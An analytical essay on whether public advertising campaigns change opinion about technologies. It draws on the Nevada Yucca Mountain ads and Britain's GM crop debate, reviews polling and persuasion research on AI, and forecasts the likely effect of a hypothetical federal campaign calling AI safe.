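In a 1991 Gallup survey for the nuclear industry, 60 percent of respondents had negative associations with the word "radiation". When the polling firm Decision Research asked 3,334 people what the phrase "underground nuclear waste storage facility" brought to mind, about 60 percent of the 10,000 answers were negative. The questions differ too much for the surveys to show a trend, but neither is evidence that years of friendly publicity had separated nuclear power from the bomb in people's minds.

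American utilities ordered many reactors before the late 1970s, but this is weak evidence that Atoms for Peace persuaded the public. Utilities, regulators and Congress made those decisions, and most people never had to vote on a reactor. The campaign may have helped by keeping the public from objecting, even if it did not persuade people.

### The Nevada Initiative

In 1987 Congress picked Yucca Mountain, a ridge about 100 miles northwest of Las Vegas, as the only site the Department of Energy would study for burying the country's used nuclear fuel. The repository would hold 70,000 tons of it. Nevada had no nuclear power plant, and most Nevadans opposed the plan. *Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste* (Slovic, Flynn and Layman) describes how the state's official opposition also hardened. In June 1989 the legislature made it illegal to store such waste in Nevada.

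The nuclear industry, not the federal government, ran the campaign to change Nevadans' minds about the Yucca Mountain waste repository. Its trade group, the American Nuclear Energy Council, planned to spend $8.7 million on advertising over three years, according to the Reno Gazette-Journal's *Friends, foes claiming support in polls on Yucca Mountain project* (1991). Citizens Against Nuclear Waste in Nevada (1993), a volunteer group that fought the repository, put the figure at $9 million. Utilities with reactors paid for the campaign through a special assessment. They were already collecting the fees that funded the federal repository program, and they needed somewhere to send their waste.

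The Department of Energy, which managed the repository program, was still involved. Its scientists appeared in the industry's ads to explain, for example, that nuclear waste would not explode. Kent Oram, one of the campaign's designers, trained department scientists to answer critics. The department also held its own public meetings. A critic quoted in SourceWatch's *Nuclear rap* complained that the department and the industry had both turned to gimmicks, including bus tours and a "nuclear boutique" near a shopping mall. The propaganda rider did not apply to advertisements that the industry paid for. It is less clear whether the rider covered the scientists' time, since GAO counts federal employees' salaries as public money.

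Much of what outsiders know about the plan comes from documents that a utility executive leaked, which Stauber and Rampton (1995) quote at length in *Nevada Bets against Nuclear Waste*. Stauber and Rampton were hostile to the industry, but the quotations are damaging even without their commentary. Television ads would provide "air cover", the campaign would hire local reporters to present the industry's side to their colleagues, and the trained scientists would form a "scientific truth response team". Once fears about safety had eased, the ads would promote the merits of nuclear energy, and the campaign would eventually "checkmate anti-nuclear forces in Nevada".

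The planners acknowledged that Nevadans had built up their fears over a lifetime, and that matching the bad press about nuclear power would cost tens of millions of dollars in Nevada alone and billions across the country. Their budget was about $7 for each of the state's 1.2 million residents, while the example campaign would spend about six cents per American.

Ron Vitto, a popular former sportscaster, narrated the ads, which began in October 1991. In one, a train moving at high speed rammed a truck carrying a waste cask to show that the cask would survive.

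### What the surveys found

Decision Research surveyed Nevadans for the state that spring, before the ads began (Flynn, Mertz and Slovic 1991, *The 1991 Nevada State Telephone Survey*). It polled them again about three weeks into the advertising. Later surveys asked similar questions.

| Survey | Respondents | Against the repository | Said the ads had a good effect on them | Said the ads had a bad effect |
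|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 1991 | More than 500 Nevadans | 74% | Under 15% (more supportive) | 32% (less supportive) |
| June–July 1992 | 701 people in the Las Vegas area | 74% | 3.3% (more trusting) | Almost 41% (less trusting) |
| Reported in spring 1994 | Nevadans | 69% | 10% (more supportive) | Almost 30% (less supportive) |

In the first of these polls, 72 percent of Nevadans had seen the ads, but nearly half of those viewers did not believe them. Stauber and Rampton attribute this poll to the industry, apparently by mistake, since the Gazette-Journal reported that opponents of the repository had released it. A Department of Energy official cited a rival poll from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, which found that people were worried about the risks but trusted the experts.

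The 1992 figures come from *Institutional Trust, Information, and Risk Perceptions* (Mushkatel and Pijawka, 1992), a telephone survey done for the state's nuclear waste office and paid for with a Department of Energy grant. It also gives 60 percent as the share of people whose trust had not changed, which must be slightly too high, because the three shares add up to 104 percent. The anti-nuclear newsletter WISE News Communique (1994) publicized the 1994 poll, also done for the state, and concluded that the ads had backfired.

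The numbers do not fully support that conclusion. People who already disliked the repository could say so by telling an interviewer that the ads had put them off. If a third of viewers had really turned against it, opposition should have risen, but it stayed at about three in four. Citizens Against Nuclear Waste in Nevada claimed that opposition rose, but the surveys do not show this. The ads may have hardened the views of people who were already opposed, which a yes-or-no question would not detect. None of the surveys had a comparison group of people who had not seen the ads, but after this much spending, a sizable benefit should have appeared somewhere.

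### Why it failed

Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1993), in *The Nevada initiative*, called the campaign a "fiasco". They argued that it failed because its managers misunderstood what the dispute was about, tried to manipulate opinion covertly and were caught, and, most importantly, did not have the public's trust. All three worked for Decision Research, the state's pollster, so they were not neutral, but the evidence supports most of their account.

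The leak did a lot of visible damage. A vice president of the trade group had testified on television that the ads were meant strictly "to inform and educate the public", and reporters compared his statement with the plan's talk of checkmate. Two Las Vegas disk jockeys regularly parodied Vitto as "Ron Ditto". A local restaurant advertised its tomatoes by putting one through the cask tests, including the one with a train. The industry stopped the ads and turned to lobbyists, who told legislators that the repository was inevitable and that Nevada should bargain for benefits.

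The leak cannot explain the first poll, however, because it ended a few weeks before the documents came out. Nevadans had already rejected the ads. Distrust probably explains more. In 1992 almost 78 percent of Las Vegas area residents thought the Department of Energy understated the risks of the repository, and 65 percent said that new information from the department was unlikely to change their minds. A neutral source would have done somewhat better. About 46 percent thought they would probably change their view if such a source told them the risks were smaller than they thought, and 56 percent if it told them the risks were greater. People are poor judges of what would persuade them, but the answers suggest that a reassuring message is less persuasive than an alarming one, even from a trusted source.

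The industry also failed to address a common complaint. A film of a train hitting a truck addressed worries about leaking casks, but about 56 percent of Nevadans surveyed in 1992 thought the government had chosen Yucca Mountain unfairly. The lobbyists' later message that the repository was inevitable could add little, because 71 percent already agreed that the government would build it whatever the state did, and people can keep objecting to a project they expect to go ahead.

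On June 29, partway through the interviews for the 1992 survey, a magnitude 5.6 earthquake struck about 12 miles from Yucca Mountain. Nearly everyone interviewed afterward had heard about it. Before the earthquake, 59 percent of those interviewed rated solving the repository problem as extremely important, compared with 68 percent of those interviewed after it. The share who saw the most serious health risk rose from 33 to 38.5 percent, though a gap that small could be chance. Months of advertising had produced no comparable shift in the industry's favor.

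Stauber and Rampton note that the Energy Department got the blame for the nuclear industry's public relations as well as for its own mistakes. An advisory panel that the energy secretary had set up in 1991 to study public trust heard repeated complaints about the industry's campaign. The panel's report, *Earning Public Trust and Confidence* (Secretary of Energy Advisory Board, 1993), concluded that distrust of the department's waste program was "not irrational" and would last a long time. The Commerce Department could run into the same problem if viewers cannot tell its AI ads from Budowich's.

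Congress approved Yucca Mountain in 2002 over Nevada's objection, and the Obama administration stopped the project about eight years later.

### Britain asks the public

In 2003 the British government had to decide whether farmers could grow GM crops commercially. *The origins of the debate*, a chapter of a book on the episode, explains that British officials had by then moved away from what scholars call the deficit model, the idea that people distrust a technology because they do not know the facts. Under that model, the remedy is an information campaign. The government instead paid about £500,000 for a national discussion called "GM Nation?", which an independent board ran alongside official reviews of the science and the economics. Its stated purpose, quoted by Gaskell (2004) in *Science policy and society*, was to give the government "meaningful information" about the range of public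 opinion, "particularly at the grass roots level".

Anyone could take part. Events ran from June 3 to July 18, from Inverness to Cornwall (GMWatch's *Most Britons oppose GM crops* (2003), a campaign site's collection of press reports). People held more than 600 local meetings and returned about 37,000 questionnaires. More than half of respondents said they never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain, and almost nine in ten were unhappy about eating GM food.

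The people who chose to fill in the questionnaire about GM crops were not representative of the country, so the organizers also recruited 77 people with no special involvement in the subject. This group met twice and researched the subject on their own between meetings. They began less hostile to GM crops than the volunteers. By the second meeting they were more willing to accept that GM crops might bring some benefits, for instance to poorer countries, but on the whole they had become more doubtful. This is some evidence against the view that information produces acceptance, though a group of 77 is too small to settle the question.

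Independent researchers from Cardiff University, the University of East Anglia and a food research institute evaluated the exercise, with access to its planning. They called it innovative but concluded that it had overstated the strength of anti-GM feeling (FoodNavigator, *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report*, 2004). The team also surveyed a representative sample of the public. A little over a third opposed GM food, about one in eight supported it, and around four in ten were neither for nor against. The volunteers' views matched the general direction of public opinion, since more people opposed GM food than supported it, but did not reflect the large neutral group. *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision making* (Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues, 2005) discusses what such surveys add to an open debate.

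The evaluators also criticized the organizers, calling the final report "over-hasty and under-resourced", and thought that things the government did and said around that time could have undermined the debate's credibility (GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised*). Friends of the Earth told reporters that key ministers were known to favor GM crops. Many participants suspected that the decision had already been made and that nothing they said would matter.

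In March 2004 the British government refused to allow GM beet and oilseed rape, mainly because farm trials had found that the weedkillers used with them left less food for wildlife. It approved one GM maize with conditions, but its owner, Bayer, abandoned it within weeks. The public debate may have contributed to the conditions, but the farm trials gave ministers a reason that was easier to defend.

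The exercise did not make people like GM food, which was not its purpose. The government learned from it that the loudest opponents were unrepresentative and that the quieter public was still unconvinced, which an advertising campaign would not have shown. The Commerce Department could learn as much about attitudes toward AI for a small fraction of $20 million, if it paired open meetings with a representative survey and had not already announced that AI is safe.

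### How far the cases apply to AI

People have more direct experience of AI than they had of nuclear power. Hardly anyone in 1955 had been near a reactor, and a Nevadan in 1991 could not test a waste cask, so people in both cases had to accept or reject what experts told them. Millions of Americans use a chatbot every day and judge it by how well it does tasks such as fixing a spreadsheet. They have less to learn from an advertisement, and they can check some of its claims themselves.

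This familiarity may help AI's reputation. Research on risk reviewed by the Council of State Governments suggests that people tolerate hazards they know and choose, such as smoking, more easily than hazards that are strange and out of their control. Asking a chatbot for a recipe is familiar and voluntary, but nobody can opt out of the risk of losing a job to AI or of a catastrophe of the sort that company leaders have warned about. People who use AI often could therefore still resent being told that it is safe.

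Nuclear energy had to overcome its association with Hiroshima, and the Atoms for Peace polls suggest it never did. AI did not begin as a weapon, but several heads of AI companies have said something close to a warning that their own products might end civilization. General Electric did not say this about its reactors.

Opinion about AI also looks less settled than opinion in Nevada was. In the 1994 poll, 62 percent of Nevadans said new information from the Department of Energy was unlikely to change their minds about the repository. Americans in 2026 were wary of AI, but many had not thought about it for long, so they are more like the undecided British of 2003. An AI campaign and its opponents therefore both have more room to move opinion than the nuclear industry had.

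The Nevada case applies best to data centers. A county that hosts one gets the construction, the noise and the new power lines, while most of the benefit goes to people elsewhere. The City Journal writer wanted officials to hold campaign stops at data center sites, where promotion is likely to meet the most resistance. Residents who ask who will pay for the power lines are raising a question of fairness, as Nevadans were. A speech about jobs doesn't address that question, just as the train didn't address the one Nevadans raised.

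The energy secretary's panel advised the department to involve local people early, keep its agreements, have senior officials show up regularly, and negotiate benefits along with money for unexpected costs. Congress's offer to Nevada was a poor model for such benefits. According to Citizens Against Nuclear Waste in Nevada, the law took away the state's right to oppose the repository if it accepted payment, which made the benefits look like payment for silence. A county that accepts tax revenue from a data center could be allowed to keep its right to object if the owner wants to double the center's size.

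Data centers should be easier to negotiate over than nuclear waste sites, because a company can usually build elsewhere, many local governments can refuse a permit, and a data center does not stay dangerous for thousands of years after it closes. But utilities, developers and county boards control the terms that matter to residents, so the Commerce Department could not offer lower electricity bills in its television spots.

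## What changes opinions about AI, and when messages backfire

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 American adults that the polling center AP-NORC ran on September 24–28, 2026. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly. The president's "hoax" posts and the company leaders' warnings that month don't seem to have changed opinion much, since 63 percent had told the Pew Research Center in February that AI was advancing too quickly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). The comparison is rough because Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16 percent did.

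Pew has also asked since 2021 whether the spread of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports that 52 percent were more concerned and 9 percent more excited in June 2026, compared with 37 and 18 percent in 2021. Nearly all the growth in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the share has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since.

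Americans have continued to grow more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. In the June survey, 71 percent expected AI to lead to fewer American jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. Five percent expected more jobs, which is what the example campaign would tell viewers to expect.

Using AI does not seem to reduce concern about it. Gottfried and colleagues found that about half of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024. People under 30 use chatbots more than older adults do, yet by June 55 percent of them were more concerned than excited about AI, the first majority Pew had recorded in that age group.

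Most Americans want AI development slowed but not stopped, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September poll. Opinion also varies by use. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, a survey of 1,330 citizens last winter, 57 percent expected AI to help medical research, but only 19 percent expected it to help the economy and 17 percent expected its overall effect on the country to be good. The department would find a friendlier audience for an ad about cancer research than for one about jobs.

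### Party and trust

A June 2025 Pew Research Center survey found that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. Polls in 2026 found gaps between the parties on most questions. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports one on whether AI's risks are "very serious."

| Opinion | Source | Democrats | Republicans |
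|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | Labow | 76% | 54% |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 77% | 53% |
| AI's risks are very serious | YouGov | 53% | 29% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | Gottfried and colleagues | 74% | 61% |
| Worried about losing work or hours to AI (employed people) | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 50% | 32% |

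Majorities of both parties still agree on three of the five. Annenberg also asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump on eight issues. AI regulation was the least polarized, but even there 73 percent of Democrats said she would have, compared with 8 percent of Republicans.

The confidence in regulation shown in the table seems to depend partly on who is in office. In 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats doubted that the government could regulate AI effectively. By 2026, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to doubt this. The technology had changed a lot in between, but that does not explain why the two groups moved in opposite directions. People would also judge a message with a Commerce Department label partly by who is in office.

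Overall trust is low regardless of who holds the White House. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63 percent of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, about the same as in 2023. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67 percent of adults disapproved of the president's handling of AI in September 2026, and that about half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle the issue. Labow reports that 39 percent trust neither party.

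### Messages about benefits and harms

Polls show where opinion is, but it takes a randomized experiment to show whether a message changes it.

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans. One short text described AI cutting energy use in buildings and monitoring pollution, while another described AI's electricity use and carbon emissions. Each came from either a scientist or a journalist, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive).

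The control group's average rating was 8.5. The favorable text raised the rating by about 20.5 points, and the unfavorable text lowered it by 29.4. These effects are large for a few paragraphs of text, probably because few people had thought much about the subject. They were measured immediately after people read the texts.

How far the effects spread matters more for the example campaign. People who read the unfavorable text also became 10.5 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity and less likely to say they would use AI in future. Their views of AI's effect on their own lives and work also worsened, though less reliably. The favorable text had no detectable effect on any of these, but it did make people somewhat keener on AI-equipped refrigerators, subsidies for AI-run heating systems and, oddly, paying for a chatbot subscription.

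A department that advertises one good use of AI should therefore expect people to think better of that use, and perhaps to buy it, without thinking much better of AI. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that some of the imbalance may come from the texts, because the favorable one was mostly about buildings and the unfavorable one was about AI in general. A campaign would still face the same difficulty, because benefits tend to be tied to particular uses, while the worries are about the whole technology.

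Changed beliefs do not always change behavior either. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* describes an experiment in which about half of 993 parents read that unrestricted AI tools could erode children's reasoning with numbers. Their beliefs on the point shifted by a sizable 0.43 standard deviations. Their own demand for the tools stayed the same, but they became more supportive of restrictions that would apply to everyone. A parent who fears that other children will get ahead has good reason to want the tools while supporting such restrictions. Similarly, an official campaign could improve people's opinion of AI without making them oppose rules for it.

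### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other worries

Some critics of AI companies have argued that warnings about human extinction distract the public from harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions and deepfakes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments from 2024 that tested this claim on 10,800 people. Two were in the United States, and one was split between the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with their opening lines, all about catastrophe, all about present harms or all about benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines differed only in content.

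The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people rated as more likely than catastrophe regardless of what they had read. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that was close to significant after correction for the number of tests. This difference did not appear in the third and largest experiment.

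The result is convincing about what people believe, but the critics' complaint is partly about attention. A survey respondent can rate both dangers highly, while a congressional committee with limited time has to choose which to address. The experiments also measured opinion right after participants finished reading, in 2024, when fewer company leaders were issuing such warnings.

Nearer dangers also affected people more in other tests. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people in which risks to jobs and to children had the most power to mobilize, and extinction had the least in every demographic group. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent were concerned about a threat to human survival, but the two results conflict less than they seem to, because people will tell a pollster they are concerned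 about dangers they would not act on.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk and discussion at Harvard, after which the audience's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 percent. People who knew least about the subject beforehand changed most. But a starting estimate of 50 percent is unusual, nobody surveyed a comparison group, and people may be most persuaded right after hearing a persuasive speaker.

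Given the order of these worries, the department's claim about jobs would address the public's most practical fear, while the president's promise about robots addresses one they hold less firmly.

### Hearing both sides, and remembering neither

Outside an experiment, people hear several messages at once. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, comes closer to those conditions. The program gave 1,202 adults a briefing and the best arguments on each side of several proposals. Between 59 and 69 percent found the arguments against testing and auditing AI convincing, including the argument that caution would hurt innovation, while between 77 and 84 percent found the arguments in favor convincing. Afterward, 79 percent wanted the government to test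 AI that makes important decisions about people, compared with 81 percent in a similar survey in 2024.

The survey had no control group, so it cannot measure how much the arguments changed anyone's opinion. But it shows that a person can find an official argument convincing and still disagree with its conclusion. An agency would miss this if it asked viewers only whether they found the ad persuasive.

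The effects also fade, sometimes very quickly, even after a conversation that answers each of a person's objections, which is a far stronger treatment than a television spot. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people moved by 12.9 percentage points after a persuasive conversation with an AI and by 7.3 after one with a human. When the researchers asked again later, the effects had shrunk to 1.9 and 0.4 points, and the human effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. A separate test with professional charity canvassers found no detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months afterward.

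### The government as the speaker

None of the American experiments described so far used the government as the messenger. Brodeur and colleagues found almost no difference between a scientist and a journalist as messengers, but people may react differently to a cabinet department promoting AI. The closest test comes from China. Zhang's (2026) *Data for Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* contains answers from 635 adults who read about AI risks from one of six sources, including the government, but no analysis. Even a clear result would be hard to apply to Americans, and the messages were about risks, not benefits.

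The department could instead rely on a better messenger, such as scientists. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which telling people about agreement among scientists increased their support for AI. The department can honestly use this approach only where scientists agree. They do for some narrow uses of AI, but not on the claims that AI will create jobs or that AI is safe.

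### How a message could backfire

A message that fails may have no effect, or it may cause a backlash. Psychologists and political scientists have proposed several ways a backlash could occur.

One reason messages backfire is reactance, the urge to resist a message that feels like pressure on one's freedom to choose. James Dillard and Lijiang Shen (2005), in *On the Nature of Reactance and Its Role in Persuasive Health Communication*, had students read messages about flossing and drinking, and found that forceful wording made them angrier and more inclined to object. An ad that calls AI safe doesn't order anyone to do anything, but many viewers will have a boss who has told them to use AI, or a data center coming to their road without their being consulted. To them, the ad may sound like part of the same pressure.

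A message meant to remove doubt can also backfire by suggesting that doubt is common. *Crafting Normative Messages to Protect the Environment* (Cialdini, 2003) describes a similar problem at Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona, where visitors kept stealing fossil wood. People took almost 8 percent of the pieces researchers had marked when a sign said that many past visitors had taken wood, but less than 2 percent when the sign only asked them not to take any. The evaluators of the federal anti-marijuana ads suspected that those ads had a similar effect.

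For AI, this danger depends on which doubt a message addresses. A department message about job losses would introduce that worry to few people, because 71 percent of Americans already expect losses. But a spot insisting that AI will not take over the world would bring the idea to viewers who had thought of AI mainly as a way to write emails, and some would wonder why the government had raised it.

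Party cues are probably the most serious danger. People use a politician's endorsement as a shortcut for judging a policy, and it can turn them against the policy as well as toward it. Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope (2019), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, told people that Trump supported either a liberal or a conservative version of a policy, and Republicans tended to move toward whichever version they had heard. Stephen Nicholson (2012), in *Polarizing Cues*, found in experiments from 2008 that an endorsement by President George W. Bush did not persuade Republicans but pushed Democrats away from the policy.

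No experiment described here attached Trump's name to a claim about AI. The polls are consistent with a party cue but don't prove one. Republicans and Democrats viewed AI companies about equally favorably in 2024, but by May 2026 Republicans viewed them more favorably and Democrats much less so, according to an Axios Harris poll reported by The Washington Times (2026). Democrats might have reacted to the president's embrace of the industry, to the executives' embrace of the president, or to the companies' own behavior. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) offers some experimental support. It shows that people give less weight to a chatbot's arguments against their misconceptions when they have been led to think it is politically biased, though this is weaker persuasion rather than a backlash.

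Finally, messages can backfire when people discover a hidden sponsor. Michael Pfau and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns*, showed people messages from groups whose names disguised the companies behind them. The messages worked at first, but when the researchers revealed the sponsors, the gains disappeared and people thought worse of the companies than before. The leak in Nevada did much the same to the nuclear industry.

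An honest label has a drawback too, because it can make an ad less persuasive. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), researchers warned some participants that an AI would try to change their views in the conversation that followed, and the warning made them harder to persuade. "Paid for by the U.S. Department of Commerce" is a similar warning. The label would leave the department with a somewhat weaker ad but no hidden sponsorship to expose, and the spending laws require disclosure anyway.

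### Studies that looked for backlash

Backlash is a popular idea that once had impressive support. *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) reported that conservatives who read that Iraq had possessed no weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had. Journalists concluded that people hold their beliefs more firmly when shown facts that contradict them.

Later researchers mostly could not reproduce the backfire effect. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people. They found no backfire, although they chose partisan subjects where it should be most likely. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, gave people evidence about gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, much of it contrary to their views. On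 average, people's views moved slightly toward the evidence, including the views of those who had disagreed with it.

Briony Swire-Thompson, Joseph DeGutis and David Lazer (2020) reviewed this literature in *Searching for the Backfire Effect* and concluded that the effect is not robust. They attributed some earlier findings to unreliable measurement. If a survey asks a badly worded question twice, many people will give different answers by chance, and some of those changes will look like backfire. Nyhan himself accepted in 2021 that corrections usually help a little. He thought the bigger problem was that their effect fades, or that politicians and the press drown it out.

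A department spot that gives an accurate fact about AI, such as how often a screening program catches a tumor, is unlikely to make viewers believe the opposite, even if they dislike the administration.

This evidence should not completely reassure the department, because the studies mostly tested information, and the example campaign contains very little. "AI is safe" is an opinion attributed to an official, which is closer to what Nicholson tested. Participants in the experiments also read a text once and answered immediately, whereas the campaign's audience would see the same 30-second ad during every football game for three months and might hear a friend make fun of it before being interviewed. I read the two literatures together as suggesting that arguments seldom cause a backlash but disliked endorsers sometimes do.

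### Losses that an average hides

Suppose the department shows its ad to a sample of viewers, 45 percent of them Republicans, 45 percent Democrats and 10 percent neither. Approval of AI rises by four points among the Republicans, falls by four among the Democrats and does not change among the rest. Because the average change is zero, a report to Congress could accurately say that the campaign had no net effect on public opinion, even though it had opened an eight-point gap between the parties on a question where they used to agree.

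Wood and Porter avoided this mistake by checking liberals and conservatives separately, which is one reason to believe their findings. Small studies often have too few people in each party to do this reliably. If researchers show an ad to half of 1,000 people, about 225 Democrats will see it and 225 will not. The margin of error on the difference between the groups is about nine points, so the researchers could not reliably detect a backlash of three or four points among Democrats.

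Splitting the data into more subgroups causes the opposite problem. An evaluator who compares 20 subgroups should expect about one significant difference by chance, and half the time it will look like a backlash. The groups worth watching are those with a reason to react badly, and evaluators should choose them before seeing the results. For AI, those would include Democrats, adults under 30 and people who live near a proposed data center.

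### A forecast for the example campaign

A campaign's effect on national opinion depends on how many people it reaches, how much it changes their views and how much of that change lasts. Multiplying the three gives a rough forecast. The numbers below are illustrations, not measurements.

Suppose the $20 million campaign reaches 60 percent of adults and raises the share of them who agree that AI will create jobs by three percentage points. Agreement among all adults would then rise by 1.8 points. If half of that gain fades within weeks, 0.9 points would remain.

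| Case | Reached | Shift among those reached | Share that lasts | Lasting national change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60% | 3 points | 50% | 0.9 points |
| Half as many people reached | 30% | 3 | 50% | 0.45 |
| Nearly everyone reached | 90% | 3 | 50% | 1.35 |
| Weaker spot | 60% | 1 | 50% | 0.3 |
| Much stronger spot | 60% | 6 | 50% | 1.8 |
| Fades as fast as the AI conversations | 60% | 3 | 14% | 0.25 |
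| No fading at all | 60% | 3 | 100% | 1.8 |
| Republicans up 5, Democrats down 3 | 60% | 0.9 on average | 50% | 0.27 |
| Everything goes well | 90% | 6 | 100% | 5.4 |

The starting case is already generous, because at the price of the first Tips anti-smoking ads, $20 million would show the average adult the spot about four times, and the department also has to pay for creators and classroom materials.

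Three points is also a lot to expect from a short spot. The Army's 50-minute film about the Battle of Britain moved several opinions about the British by three points or less. In *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context, Message, Sender, or Receiver* (2020), Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck pooled 59 experiments with presidential campaign ads and found an average effect on vote choice of about 0.7 points. Viewers probably have weaker opinions about AI than about presidential candidates, so an AI spot might have a larger effect, but one point is still at least as plausible as three.

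Because the inputs multiply, halving any of them halves the result, and a campaign that is mediocre on all three achieves almost nothing. If a campaign reaches 30 percent of people and shifts their opinion by one point, and 14 percent of that shift lasts, the change is 0.04 points. The department has the least control over how long the effect lasts, because a single payment of $20 million leaves nothing for reminders.

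In the starting case, a 0.9-point change would be roughly 2.4 million adults, at about $8 each. That is a low cost per person, but the department would be paying only for a different answer to a survey question. The share of Americans expecting job losses rose by seven points in two years without any campaign against AI on this scale. A few large layoffs could undo the department's work in a month.

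A difference of 0.9 points would also be hard to distinguish from the effect of question wording. In *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, support for government oversight of AI ranged from 59 to 78 percent depending on how the pollsters described that oversight.

The forecast also leaves out the opposition. In Brodeur and colleagues' study, the unfavorable text moved people about 1.4 times as far as the favorable one. If critics reached the same 60 percent with an equally well-made ad and that ratio held, the department's ad would move viewers three points toward its position and the critics' ad would move them 4.3 points away. If half of each shift lasted, national opinion would end up about 0.4 points lower. As far as anyone knows, critics do not have $20 million for this, and the effects of two opposing ads may not simply add up. But critics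 also benefit from free unfavorable messages in news coverage of layoffs and the companies' own warnings.

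## How promoting AI affects warnings about its risks

A campaign that barely changes opinions of AI could still affect how people respond when officials have to warn them about it. Suppose that in the fourth month of the example campaign, federal testers find that a popular chatbot tells people on blood thinners to take common painkillers that can make them bleed. The Commerce Department, whose ads call AI safe, would then have to tell the same viewers not to rely on it for advice about their medicines. Researchers know a good deal about how earlier reassurances affected the public's response to hazards in beef, vaccines and nuclear power, but much less about AI.

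### How promotion could help

People who understand a technology can make better use of a warning about it. Someone who knows that a chatbot composes its answers from patterns in text will see why it can get a drug dose wrong, and will guess that other chatbots may too. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel, 2025) found that people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it, partly because it seemed magical to them. Teaching people how AI works probably makes them more careful with it. That supports neutral instruction, but not the example campaign, which doesn't explain how AI works.

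Exaggerated fear also does damage. In October 1995, British regulators announced that newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of a dangerous blood clot. The statement was true, but the risk had risen from about one woman in 7,000 to two in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (Gigerenzer et al., 2007) linked the scare to an estimated 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales. Pregnancy also carries a higher risk of clots than those pills did.

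False alarms can also teach people to ignore real warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false alarms. Officials who think the public is overreacting to AI may therefore have a real problem, but advertising is an odd way to solve it. The British regulators should have given both numbers, and a television advertisement calling the pill safe would not have done that.

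The best argument for promotion is that people tend to believe a speaker who argues against his own apparent interest. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams (1966) had students read statements about the courts by a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued that prosecutors should have less power, but was very persuasive when he argued that they should have more. Similarly, people would be unlikely to suspect the Commerce Department of exaggerating a chatbot's mistakes after it had praised AI for months.

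The comparison is imperfect because the criminal had not spent the previous months telling the students the opposite. The department would be correcting itself, and viewers would have to decide whether it had been mistaken or dishonest the first time.

### Whether trust is easier to lose than to win

Paul Slovic, the psychologist who helped survey Nevadans about Yucca Mountain, argued in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He asked 103 college students how 45 imaginary news items about a nuclear power plant would affect their trust in its managers. The students expected bad news, such as a cover-up of safety problems, to reduce their trust far more than good news would increase it. The only favorable item that had much effect described a board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to shut the plant down.

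Slovic gave several reasons for the difference. Accidents and lies are events that people notice and remember, while safety mostly consists of nothing happening. People also find sources of bad news more credible than sources of good news. Once they distrust an institution, they avoid dealing with it, so they seldom see anything that would change their minds.

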